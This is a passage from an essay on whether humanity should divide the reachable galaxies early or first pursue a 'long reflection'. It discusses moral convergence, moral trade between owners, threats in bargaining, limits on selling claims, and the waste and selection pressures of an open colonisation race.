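Their conclusion also has an awkward consequence, which they acknowledge. If most good futures achieve less than half of what is possible, then a 60% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than the certainty of many futures that sound wonderful. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the view. They can reject it and still think a quick division is premature, because in the illustration where the wrong view is worth 0.9, waiting is better if delay puts less than 3% at stake. But they should tolerate much less risk of losing everything.

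A narrow target is also harder for reflection to hit, which the last row of the table allows for. Even if reflection almost always failed, raising the chance of success from 1% to 5% would be worth a quarter of everything. So critics of early division need some confidence that reflection does better than chance, but not that it would succeed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also deny that there is a safe default. Some environmentalists, and people who think preventing suffering matters most, might see any settlement of the galaxies as a catastrophe. Others think that leaving the galaxies as an eternal nature reserve would waste nearly everything. Nobody can reasonably demand that the world delay a division until it finds one that no moral view condemns.

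### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for improving on present values is the long reflection, a period of moral inquiry before humanity makes irreversible choices about the far future. As MacAskill described it in 2018 interviews, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then debate what is valuable for tens of thousands of years, without settling the stars or organising civilisation around any one ideal. In one interview he suggested a million years. MacAskill compared the delay to the few minutes a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career.

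Ord made the long reflection the second of three stages in *The Precipice* (2020), after humanity secures itself against catastrophe and before it fulfils its potential. Ord and MacAskill have left the details open, partly by design. MacAskill wants as little as possible fixed in advance, including the method of moral inquiry. He would start with improvements that look good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation. AIs could supply arguments, but people would make the final judgement, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell a superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy with the idea that there is a right answer to find.

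In July 2026 Ord restated the proposal in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by Wei Dai. He hopes the reflection will last thousands of years, and treats millions as the upper limit before the loss of galaxies becomes appreciable. He would not set up a formal body to run it, since that might get it stuck. For three thousand years philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's morals in a disorderly way, often while very few people were free to think about such things. Ord's proposal is mainly that nobody should cut this process short. He also wants science to establish what is physically possible before anyone commits to a path, and he expects all this to happen before superintelligence. *AI 2040*, by contrast, would have superintelligences solve the philosophical problems.

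MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls viatopia, a state in which humanity is well placed to reach excellent futures even though nobody yet knows what they look like. Forethought illustrates it with a lost traveller who climbs to higher ground. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that trying to lock in today's best guesses risks entrenching errors that nobody can yet see. A treaty signed soon on who owns which galaxies would lock in such a guess unless it allowed for revision.

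### Whether reflection would converge

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that reflection would find a single answer, because there may not be one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks some ways of life may be worth choosing for their own sake and still be incompatible. For example, Europeans have admired both classical and Christian ideals for two thousand years, but nobody has built a state on classical ideals without violating Christian ones. It is also not obvious that a bigger or longer debate would settle questions that can't be worked out like sums. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, themselves doubt that most people would converge on the best values.

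A commenter on Dai's essay gave a more mundane reason for doubt. Anyone who wants to reflect has to choose what to read first, and everything she reads will affect how she interprets the rest. Even with a perfect memory and unlimited intelligence, someone who started with Western philosophy might reach very different conclusions than if she had started with Eastern philosophy.

If well-informed people still disagreed after a very long time, MacAskill would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact to agree on. They could then compromise, he suggests, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another part pursuing pure bliss. In the two-view illustration, if reflection ended in a permanent split, with half the galaxies going to each view, the outcome would be worth 0.55, the same as choosing now. The delay would have gained nothing, but it would have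 lost almost nothing if the peace held. Reflection can also help without producing agreement, by ruling out the worst candidates. For example, people might still disagree about whether art matters more than pleasure but have settled whether digital minds can suffer.

### Whether reflection would go astray

Reflection that leads people to confident error is worse than reflection that leaves them in disagreement. In the two-view illustration, if outside pressure or vanity led people to the wrong view 60% of the time, reflecting would be worth 0.46, which is less than choosing at once.

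Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, expects trouble of this kind. In his view, humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and badly overestimate their competence at both. Much of their moral behaviour is a contest for status. Flattery, charismatic leaders and plausible arguments easily lead them astray, and they don't understand philosophy well enough to know how to fix any of this. He thinks these flaws are a bigger problem than a lack of time to think, so he proposes a long self-correction in place of a long reflection. He thinks people have made progress on the flaws over a very long time, for reasons he calls mysterious, and hopes they could continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

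Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. But he is thinking of traps like those societies have met before, and his expectation may not hold in a world full of persuasive AI. A commenter worried that if people hand much of their thinking to AIs, most of what is said will come from a few systems, and people will lose the variety of blind spots that lets them correct one another. Dai also disagrees with Ord about the order. Ord wants safety first and reflection afterwards, while Dai thinks humanity won't be safe until it has largely corrected its flaws, because they could derail the process at any point.

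Stocker worries that people engaged in moral reflection may defend whatever made their own society possible. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery while living in a slave society. If people reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, its philosophers might be unwilling to conclude that those AIs had mattered. This suggests that a world should hesitate to build its reflection on practices it may later need to condemn. An early division would be such a practice, since philosophers who owned a few galaxies each would have an interest in concluding that the division was just.

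The strongest objection to option value in general comes from Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, though Gloor was writing about extinction. He argues that an open choice is valuable only if the people who eventually make it will choose well. If careful and modest altruists end up in control, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. The outcomes to fear are those in which things go badly wrong and nobody careful is in charge, and there an open choice helps very little. To apply this to galaxies, suppose there is only a 30% chance that the claimants would act on what they learned from reflection, and that otherwise they would do what they would have done anyway. Reflecting first is then worth about 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the largest loss worth accepting falls from 33% to about 13%.

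### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects less to moral reflection than to delaying irreversible change while it takes place. He argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that happen to go the same way, and that within a few decades these add up to changes so broad that reversing them would take enormous effort. Preventing such change for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, which he thinks would amount to world government. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block the end, and the regime might last forever, which would make the long reflection itself a value lock-in.

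Ord calls this a straw man, saying that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to ban all new technology and choice. The restraint would apply to radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This answers much of the objection, because a world that banned only interstellar launches could go on changing its families, laws, religions and tastes. But Hanson's smaller point still holds: these ordinary changes would shape the values of whoever eventually made the decision. Ord can accept that, since he regards ordinary change as the way morals have improved so far, but someone who sees only drift in the historical record can't.

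Even a narrow ban would need to be enforced. Stocker argues that the race incentive would lead everyone to expect somebody to break the wait, which gives each party more reason to break it first. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. He also argues that reaching safety in the first place would take decisions, about world government or altering human beings, that the reflection itself should consider. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum also includes the argument that reducing existential risk inescapably trades off against keeping moral options open. This is probably true to some degree, but some decisions are still better made before others. A civilisation might have to decide how to control nuclear weapons before it has finished its moral philosophy, and still leave dividing the galaxies for later.

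This point gives supporters of an early division little advantage, because their treaty also needs an enforcer, and needs it for as long as the shares last, while waiting requires one only until the reflection ends. A shorter reflection would reduce the problem. Stocker considers whether advanced computers might do in days the thinking that would take humanity millennia, using an estimate that a planet-sized machine could perform in one second a million times as many operations as all human brains in history. But he notes that someone must first build that machine and decide what it should compute, and could make mistakes in doing so. The machine's users would also have to believe its answer, which might take longer than computing it.

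### If there is no moral truth

Moral anti-realists think moral claims are neither true nor false, or are true only relative to somebody's attitudes. To them, calling present values "mistaken" sounds like calling somebody's favourite colour mistaken.

Most anti-realists can still say that a person is wrong about what she would want if she knew more. A commenter on Dai's essay imagined a high-school student who believes she wants to be a doctor, mainly because her parents would be proud. After more than ten years of training, she starts work and hates it. Finding this out earlier would have been a gain by her own standards. Similarly, someone might fill a galaxy with simple pleasure because he thinks happiness is plainly good, when a better look at the result would have horrified him.

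Economists have made a related case that doesn't depend on moral truth. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that uncertainty about future preferences can by itself give strong reasons for conservation. A planner who doesn't know what people will want should be slow to destroy what they might want. But the planner is serving those future people, whatever they turn out to prefer. The result gives a claimant no reason to wait if she cares about her present convictions and regards her possible later ones as corruption, like a devout believer who fears losing her faith.

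Others in the discussion went further and denied that people have settled values to discover. On this view, human values work in familiar situations, but people have to choose how to extend them to unfamiliar ones, and there is more than one legitimate way to do it. One participant added that if he endorses a way of reflecting, then whatever comes out of it is what he values. He conceded that he doesn't yet know which way he would endorse and that finding out is partly discovery, which is enough to give him a reason to take his time.

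Anti-realism does more to weaken the case for making everyone wait. An anti-realist may want to reflect before using her own galaxy, but she has no grounds for telling her neighbour that his considered conclusion is mistaken. She can still dislike it and bargain with him over it. The natural arrangement for her may be to give each person a share and let them reflect for as long as they like.

### Reflecting after the division

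Realists can also suggest dividing the galaxies first and reflecting afterwards, which is the strongest reply to the claim that an early division is premature. An owner with a secure title to a galaxy can leave it alone for ten thousand years while she thinks, and lose on average about two parts in a million of her share. A division might make reflection easier, because an owner who trusts the treaty doesn't need to race her rivals.

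MacAskill himself raised the possibility in 2018 of dividing the universe into ten billion equal parts, giving one to each living person, and letting them trade. He guessed that each person would get a thousand galaxies, far more than the two that Ord's count allows. He thought this would produce a pretty good outcome if the shares were enforceable, though perhaps not the best one, because many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. He hoped that well-informed owners with vast amounts of time would converge on it.

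The two-view illustration shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose owners who reflect reach the right view 80% of the time, and the rest act on their present views, which are right half the time. If every owner reflects, the division is worth 0.82 and signing early loses nothing. If only half reflect, it is worth 0.685. Waiting would gain the remaining 0.135 only if shared reflection would persuade the people who would not reflect alone.

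Moral reflection would plausibly persuade some claimants before a division, because they need one another's signatures and so have to offer reasons that others can accept and listen to some in return. After the division, nobody has to convince anyone else, and owners can shut out the kind of outsiders who have been the source of much moral correction, including people the powerful did not want to hear.

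Someone who would refuse to reflect after receiving galaxies might also refuse to join a shared inquiry beforehand, or reject its result. Delaying the division would then do nothing to improve his choices, and someone could seize the galaxies in the meantime. A demagogue could also take over a single worldwide debate and mislead everyone at once. Ten billion owners reflecting separately would probably make different mistakes, unless they all relied on the same few AI advisers.

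Some errors, however, lie in the division itself, and no single owner can repair them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a rule of first come, first served might leave a few people owning space, while equal shares with little trade might give much of it to people who have no use for it or who use it for harm. The signatories may also have left out somebody who should have had a share. An owner who concluded after a thousand years of thought that digital minds had deserved a share could give them her own galaxies, but not anyone else's.

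## Whether trade between owners could repair a bad division

That owner could still trade with her neighbours. If one of them cares little about what happens in his galaxy, she might offer him something he wants more in return for handing the galaxy to the digital minds. Supporters of an early division can argue from such deals that a poor first division need not determine how people finally use the galaxies, provided the treaty spreads shares widely and lets owners trade them.

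### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade that exists only because the parties hold different moral views. For example, Victoria avoids meat because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight poverty, but he eats meat and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, but both think the outcome is morally better, so Ord would call the trade pure. If Victoria instead paid a stranger to give up meat, Ord would call the trade mixed, because she would gain morally and the stranger would gain only money.

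Even opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both think is a good charity. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) applies similar reasoning to struggles for power, in which parties with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

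People freely accept a deal only if they prefer it to what would happen without one, which Ord calls the default. In a divided universe, the default is that each owner does as she likes with her own galaxies. The treaty therefore sets each owner's default, and an owner with a large share can turn down offers that an owner with a small share would accept.

### Two owners and a compromise

Suppose Hana and Tomas each own half the reachable galaxies. Hana cares only about bliss and Tomas only about wisdom. On Hana's scale, the outcome scores 1 if every galaxy is full of bliss, and a galaxy devoted to wisdom adds nothing. Tomas's scale swaps bliss and wisdom. If they ignore each other, each gets 0.5.

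In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which they call a hybrid good. If this society scores 0.8 on both Hana's and Tomas's views, they both gain by creating it everywhere. If it scores 0.4 on both, they make no deal.

A mixture that favors one side can still be worth adopting if that side compensates the other. Suppose a mixture scores 0.7 for Hana and 0.4 for Tomas. Tomas would refuse to adopt it everywhere, because his score would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. But if they adopt it in four-fifths of the galaxies and devote the rest to wisdom, Hana gets 0.56 and Tomas gets 0.52. Ord describes side payments like this one, and lotteries, as ways to reach a deal when neither party would accept the other's plan outright.

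The first division still matters, though. If Hana owns 90% of the galaxies, using the earlier mixture, which scores 0.8 on both views, in every galaxy would lower her score from 0.9 to 0.8. She might accept it in up to half the galaxies and keep the rest for bliss, which would leave her with at least 0.9 and give Tomas at most 0.4. That is four times what Tomas could get alone, but half what he would have gotten if the treaty had given them equal shares.

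Compromise can be easier when each owner hates how the other would use the galaxies. If Hana and Tomas each think the other's use is as bad as their own is good, an equal split is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to each of them. Even the mixture worth 0.4 is then better than the split, for the same reason that Rebecca and Christopher preferred Oxfam.

Owners who want different galaxies needn't mix their uses at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia that fits in the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes everything else, both get nearly all they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the majority values the Milky Way at 99 points out of 100 and all other galaxies together at 1 point, and the small group values them the other way around. Each side gets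 50 points if both regions are split in half, but 99 if they then swap halves. Owners might also gain from swaps because some want planets like Earth and others want beautiful scenery, or because some are more willing to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

A small minority can do well through trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could probably buy most of the coins, because their owners care about them less than he does. Similarly, if most owners are indifferent to digital minds and could treat them well at little cost, the few who care could pay them to do it. This could work even if, as critics of early division fear, people with better values fail to persuade the others.

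### Views that want everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade of this kind is the most likely way for humanity to achieve most of the value it could. They assume that only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million if weighted by power, would find the right moral view and want to act on it. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise that estimate, but only to 5–10%.

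Trade helps least when both parties have linear returns, meaning each further galaxy is worth as much to them as the one before. If each also has a very particular idea of the best use, no mixture of uses will satisfy both. Trade can be even harder between people with similar views. Suppose Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them would probably get a better deal from Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

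In the toy model, a future's value is the product of five scores. A mixture that gets 0.8 on each of Hana's five scores is worth only 0.33 to her, so she would rather keep her half and ignore Tomas. The mixture would have to get about 0.87 on all five to be worth adopting everywhere.

Trade among people who want ever more galaxies, then, would leave the holders of the right view with roughly what they started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among such people as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of those who keep wanting more and, with equal shares, would start with about 1% of that group's galaxies. They would do much better if most of the population wanted only a few things close to home.

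The timing of bargaining also matters. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, the parties choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if such bargaining happened now, ordinary goods might give many people most of what they want, which would leave the distant galaxies for those who care about them. Once people are very rich, their remaining wants may be ones that more galaxies would always help satisfy, which would make buying them out much harder. This is an advantage of dividing and trading early, but early buyers will have had less time to work out what the galaxies should be used for.

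### Threats and concentrated ownership

Bargaining can also make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Carrying out threats could do great harm even if it rarely happened. Suppose a galaxy used to carry out a threat is fifty times as bad as a well-used galaxy is good. If threats take up 1% of the galaxies, they cancel about half the value of the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people with the right moral view would be less willing to make threats, and so might lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

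They think that if threats could be prevented, trade would fall well short of the best futures only on linear views. If carrying out threats used even a small share of resources, they would expect a mostly great future only on views that cap the total value of the universe, subtract bad from good before applying the cap, and don't weigh bad much more heavily than good. They have not studied threats in depth. Little has been published about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040* would rule out some of the cruellest threats, but not a threat to fill a galaxy with something a neighbouring owner finds blasphemous.

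Ord raises a milder version of the problem. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. A galaxy's owner could likewise announce a plan that others find ugly and wait for offers to drop it. Ord expects this to limit the gains from moral trade but not to make such trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse.

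Trade also needs at least one owner who wants the right thing. If one person in a thousand would come to hold the right view and three people picked at random own everything, there is a 0.3% chance that any of them would hold it. If eight billion people each have a share, about eight million of them would. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a great future through trade. They also include majority rule, because most voters might ban something that they don't value but a minority values highly, and then no owner could trade for it.

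### Bargains between distant galaxies

The argument so far assumes that owners keep their word and that the legal system behind their shares survives. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the second assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible and negotiation very easy, since each owner could have countless AI delegates looking for good deals. But these delegates couldn't remove the difficulties that distance creates.

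In an example from Forethought, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl probably look much like computers running hedonium. Even if Earl could tell them apart, news of Andy's cheating would take two million years to arrive, and Earl would have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Andy's other trading partners might take even longer to find out.

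Ord suggests that trading partners on Earth can check on each other from time to time and call off the deal if one side cheats, or put money into a fund that they lose if they cheat. Earl and Andy would wait four million years for each exchange of messages. Reports from seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could never get back to Earth.

Forethought suggests that the superintelligent guard on each probe could also enforce contracts, if both parties ask it to. The guard would need to be able to inspect how the colony uses its computers. Forethought acknowledges that a flaw common to all the guards would endanger every settled star system. Perfect enforcement also creates a smaller lock-in, because if Earl and Andy both come to regret their deal, the guard will go on enforcing it unless the contract includes a way to end it.

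Owners could avoid many of these problems by trading before launch. Two owners on Earth could quickly swap galaxies, or inspect each other's probes to check that both will carry out the mixed use they agreed on. But they would have to make these deals before most of the moral learning that trade was supposed to let them act on.

Ord also worries about what he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. No contract can settle this, and it gets harder to judge the longer a deal lasts. If someone accepts payment to leave a galaxy wild, the buyer can check that it stays wild, but nobody can check whether the owner ever meant to settle it.

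### Whether owners should be free to sell

In July 2026, a critic of the epilogue to *AI 2040* objected that letting people sell their claims would turn the distribution of wealth in the decade AGI arrived into a permanent distribution of galaxies. The critic stressed that the treaty's designers choose whether to allow free sale, and still thought humanity would be lucky to get the rest of the plan.

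The critic fears a repeat of Russia's voucher privatization. In the early 1990s, the government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what the state had owned. The comparison is not exact, because some of the largest fortunes came from auctions in 1995, when the government let banks take stakes in oil and metals companies for little money. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented that.

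The critic thinks the inequality would matter even if everybody were rich by today's standards. Beyond a certain size, a bigger mansion adds little to its owner's life, but more usable energy could extend life almost without limit. Someone with one galaxy might therefore live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

The thousandfold figure assumes that an owner can spend all her galaxies on one life. An owner of a thousand scattered galaxies, most of them unable to send anything home, would have a thousand copies of herself living in parallel, and it is far from obvious that this amounts to a longer life. Differences in lifespan would matter more in the nearer galaxies, which most people would probably prefer.

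The critic would make shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell their galaxies, use them as collateral for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. Laws already forbid people to sell their organs, and in the United States they can't sign away Social Security benefits. The critic thinks the resources would not go to waste, because nearly everyone would eventually find a use for them, if only to mine their galaxy and send the output home. Sending the output home would work only for the nearer galaxies.

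The obvious objection is that the rule would block trades that benefit both sides. The critic replies that the law already stops people from selling their own future, since nobody may sell herself into slavery, even willingly. This reply is persuasive if a galaxy determines how long its owner will live, but less so if the owner will never visit or hear from it.

Applied strictly, the rule might also stop Hana and Tomas from making their deal, because a permanent promise to use a galaxy in a certain way is hard to distinguish from a very long lease. Inalienable shares prevent the rich from buying up the universe, but they also fix who owns each galaxy. If an owner's plans are bad, they can improve only if she or her heirs change their minds.

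Someone else in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would or could sell. The treaty would create so much new property at once that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to part with it. Many people would also keep their claims for other reasons, such as wanting the inhabitants to worship them. But a shortage of money wouldn't prevent sales if people were willing to sell for little. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, enough to offer half the world's population about $4,000 each for their claims. Many people would accept that today, especially if they doubted that the treaty would last. People as rich as those in the epilogue would be much less tempted, so the danger is greatest if sales begin before the new wealth has reached everyone.

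Free sale also would not reliably bring galaxies to the people with the best plans for them. The price a buyer will pay depends on how rich she is as well as how much she cares, and she may want galaxies as collector's items, as sites for shrines to herself, or to own more than a rival. The giving of today's billionaires is not encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they could spend about $800 billion a year without shrinking their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%.

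A treaty could instead allow owners to exchange galaxies, and promises about how to use them, but forbid payment in money or other assets on Earth. Hana and Tomas could then make their deal, but nobody could use a fortune from the 2020s to buy a billion galaxies. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a buyer could give the seller a house as a present the following year. It would also leave someone who cares nothing about space with a galaxy she can't exchange for anything she wants.

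### Those with nothing to trade

Farmed animals, people left out of the treaty and people not yet born own nothing to trade. In the past, many groups that suffered injustice won change through protests, strikes and persuasion. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens can't do this, and that the makers of digital minds could design them to enjoy servitude and never complain. In a divided universe, such beings would depend on an owner who cares enough about them to pay the other owners to treat them well.

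Trade between owners could also harm beings who are excluded from it. Two people might each agree to supply digital servants for the other's favourite project, and both might consider the result an improvement. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse in the view of people outside it. He thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but that offers little reassurance about beings who can't take part.

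He also doubts that trade would make the world worse by the standards of the correct moral view, even if nobody holds it, because human moral views are probably close to it. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about how narrow the target is, views close to the correct one are not enough. Trade could then keep improving the future a little on every view that owners hold, while most of the possible value would still be lost.

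Some owners will refuse to bargain because they don't regard what they own as for sale. Some Jews would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. No offer of galaxies is likely to settle that dispute. Distant galaxies have no such history, but people can have equally firm convictions about what sorts of beings should exist anywhere.

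Others will be willing to trade but ask for too much. *carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by advising readers not to settle for fewer than three galaxies. If all eight billion people took the advice, they would demand at least 24 billion galaxies, more than the 20 billion within reach. Ord notes that hard bargaining can lose much of the benefit both sides could have had.

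There may eventually be nobody to bargain with in most of the universe. An instruction to disregard outside advice would block offers as well as arguments. For example, someone with a much better use for a galaxy full of temples could offer ten galaxies for it and get no reply.

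## What an open race costs compared with an early division

An early division could still be the better choice, despite these faults, if a world without one would be worse. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects that without an agreement the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs a galaxy first keeps it indefinitely. He thinks this could waste almost all of the future's potential value. Racers might use up resources to go faster, or fight and neglect safety before anyone launches. The race might also favor those who want only to expand, and the winner's values could become as permanent as any fixed by a treaty.

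### Burning resources for speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where a race would eventually lead. In his model, space is mostly empty, with scattered oases such as stars. Colonists land at an oasis, build an economy there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it. The colonists have varied aims, and nobody coordinates them.

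Suppose that each colony at the front of the expansion launches enough seeds for two to survive on average. Some of these colonies' descendants could leave a little sooner or aim a little farther without dying out, and they would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until each colony at the front uses everything it has built to launch seeds, and only one of those seeds survives, on average, to found another colony.

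Much of that effort goes into surviving the trip. Suppose that dust destroys all but one in a trillion ordinary seeds. Halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises the rate to one in a thousand. A colony at the front would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each seed for the first improvement alone.

Hanson's racers leave many oases unused, because the few colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to develop what they have. The unused oases are still a loss to anyone who hoped people would live there. Colonists suited to the front also wait to launch until economic growth slows, because an economy whose growth is still speeding up can supply many more seeds later.

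Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a way to expand that uses much less energy. To judge how easily aliens could have reached the Milky Way, they calculated what humans would need to reach other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and flies directly from near the Sun to its target galaxy. With fusion rockets for braking, it weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take about six hours of the Sun's output, even if collectors captured only a third of the sunlight and launchers wasted half of that.

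With antimatter for braking, the probes would weigh 5 kilograms and travel at 99% of the speed of light. Sending 40 to each of 4.1 billion galaxies would take a little over two hours of sunlight. This count of galaxies is lower than Ord's partly because it includes only bright ones. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight, still a very short time by cosmic standards.

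If racers expanded like this, they would waste very little. Even burning the whole Milky Way to launch probes would use up only one galaxy out of billions. But Armstrong and Sandberg did not design their probes to beat a rival. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on their model, points out that competition within an expanding species might lead it to other strategies.

In their formulas, the energy needed to launch a probe and the fuel needed to stop it rise steeply with speed, and a smaller grain of dust can destroy a faster probe. The figures below extend their antimatter case, using the same unshielded probe and list of targets, and ignore the expansion of space when comparing arrival times.

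| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | How long after light it arrives, over a billion light-years | Probes needed per distant galaxy | Sun's output used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 million years | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 million years | 17,000 | 2.7 years |
| 99.99% | 100,000 years | 220 billion | 800 million years |

The last row is not a realistic estimate, since a civilisation in that position would build shields. It could also stop on the way, which would take fewer resources. Ten shorter flights at 99.99% of light speed would each need only about 14 probes for one to survive. Rebuilding would take a few decades at each stop, which is very little compared with the almost 10 million years gained over a rival travelling at 99%.

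Racers therefore have a reason to return to something like Hanson's hops, using some of the resources at each stop for the next launch. One reader who reworked Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation also thought that expanding in steps was more efficient and more plausible, and found Hanson's picture closer to his own. How much each stop would use up depends on how quickly a colony could harvest most of a star's energy and put it into probes. Forethought, writing about probe guards, says the likely size of the waste is unclear, but suggests that the guards could enforce rules against racing.

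### Selection for expansion

A race could also determine who the colonists are. In one thought experiment, two neighbouring civilisations start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. If providing good lives slows the Eudaimonians down much, the Locusts will get nearly everything.

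Suppose a colony's industry must grow a billionfold before it can launch, and the Locusts double theirs every year. The Eudaimonians spend a tenth of their output on living well, so their industry grows a tenth more slowly. The Locusts are ready to launch after 30 years and the Eudaimonians after about 33. If both travel to distant galaxies in three stages, the Eudaimonians arrive about ten years later on a journey of hundreds of millions of years. If both stop every ten light-years across the Milky Way, making 10,000 stops, the Eudaimonians fall more than 30,000 years behind and find nearly every star taken.

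The Eudaimonians could also spread first and enjoy life later, if spreading leaves them enough resources. In the long-range model, spreading uses almost none of them. At the frontier in Hanson's model, colonies use everything they have to keep spreading, because any colony that saves something falls behind.

Selection also requires variation. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or change from one generation to the next. If AIs keep restoring each colony's original goals, few new kinds of colonist will appear, and selection will act almost entirely on the kinds that left Earth. The technology that makes lock-in possible would therefore prevent Eudaimonians from slowly turning into Locusts and Locusts from improving.

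Hanson (2008) later put the point in terms of personalities. Some of our descendants might strip their surroundings as fast as they can, while others might try to disturb theirs as little as possible. Which mix wins depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. An early division would be one way to coordinate, but a speed limit would provide some of the same coordination without deciding who owns what.

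### The struggle for the Sun

Six hours of sunlight is a small amount of energy only for somebody who has already surrounded the Sun with collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building these from Mercury. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, machines would mine the planet, turn the rock into collectors and use the extra power to mine faster. On their assumptions, this takes 31 years, and most of the planet is mined in the last four.

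A party with only a thousandth of the finished swarm could launch the whole fusion fleet in about 250 days. Several powers with modest swarms could therefore all send probes to every reachable galaxy, and none could shut out the rest just by launching first. A power that wanted all the galaxies would have to keep its rivals away from the Sun.

In one model, rivals compete first for the Earth, with advanced AI or machines that copy themselves, then for the solar system, with a swarm of collectors, and finally for the galaxy, with the fastest ships. The accompanying guess is that the Earth stage settles about 70% of the long-term outcome and the solar-system stage about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the interstellar stage.

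To show why, he imagines two would-be conquerors in about 2040. One sends a ship to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri, while the other builds one around the Sun. With foreseeable technology, the voyage would be hard to finish in much less than a century. If the ship needs lasers to accelerate, the conqueror at home can interfere with them, and if it also needs them to slow down, he can make it overshoot its target. His own swarm gives him the power to send probes to thousands of stars. Two powers might not be able to share the Sun peacefully either, since each could keep moving its collectors closer to the Sun to shade the other's, until the heat became too great.

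If this is right, the main danger of an open race is what people would do on Earth and in the solar system to win it. Some analysts of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence argue that the assumptions that make racing look necessary also make it unwise. A prize that lets the winner dominate everybody gives the leader a strong reason to skip safety tests and gives the others a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader while they still can.

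### How much a short lead is worth

Under the three-stage model, a small lead in an open race could grow into a huge one because each collector helps to build more, although some people doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to win. After four years of this growth, the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. A rival who noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up with a leader who began with $500 million.

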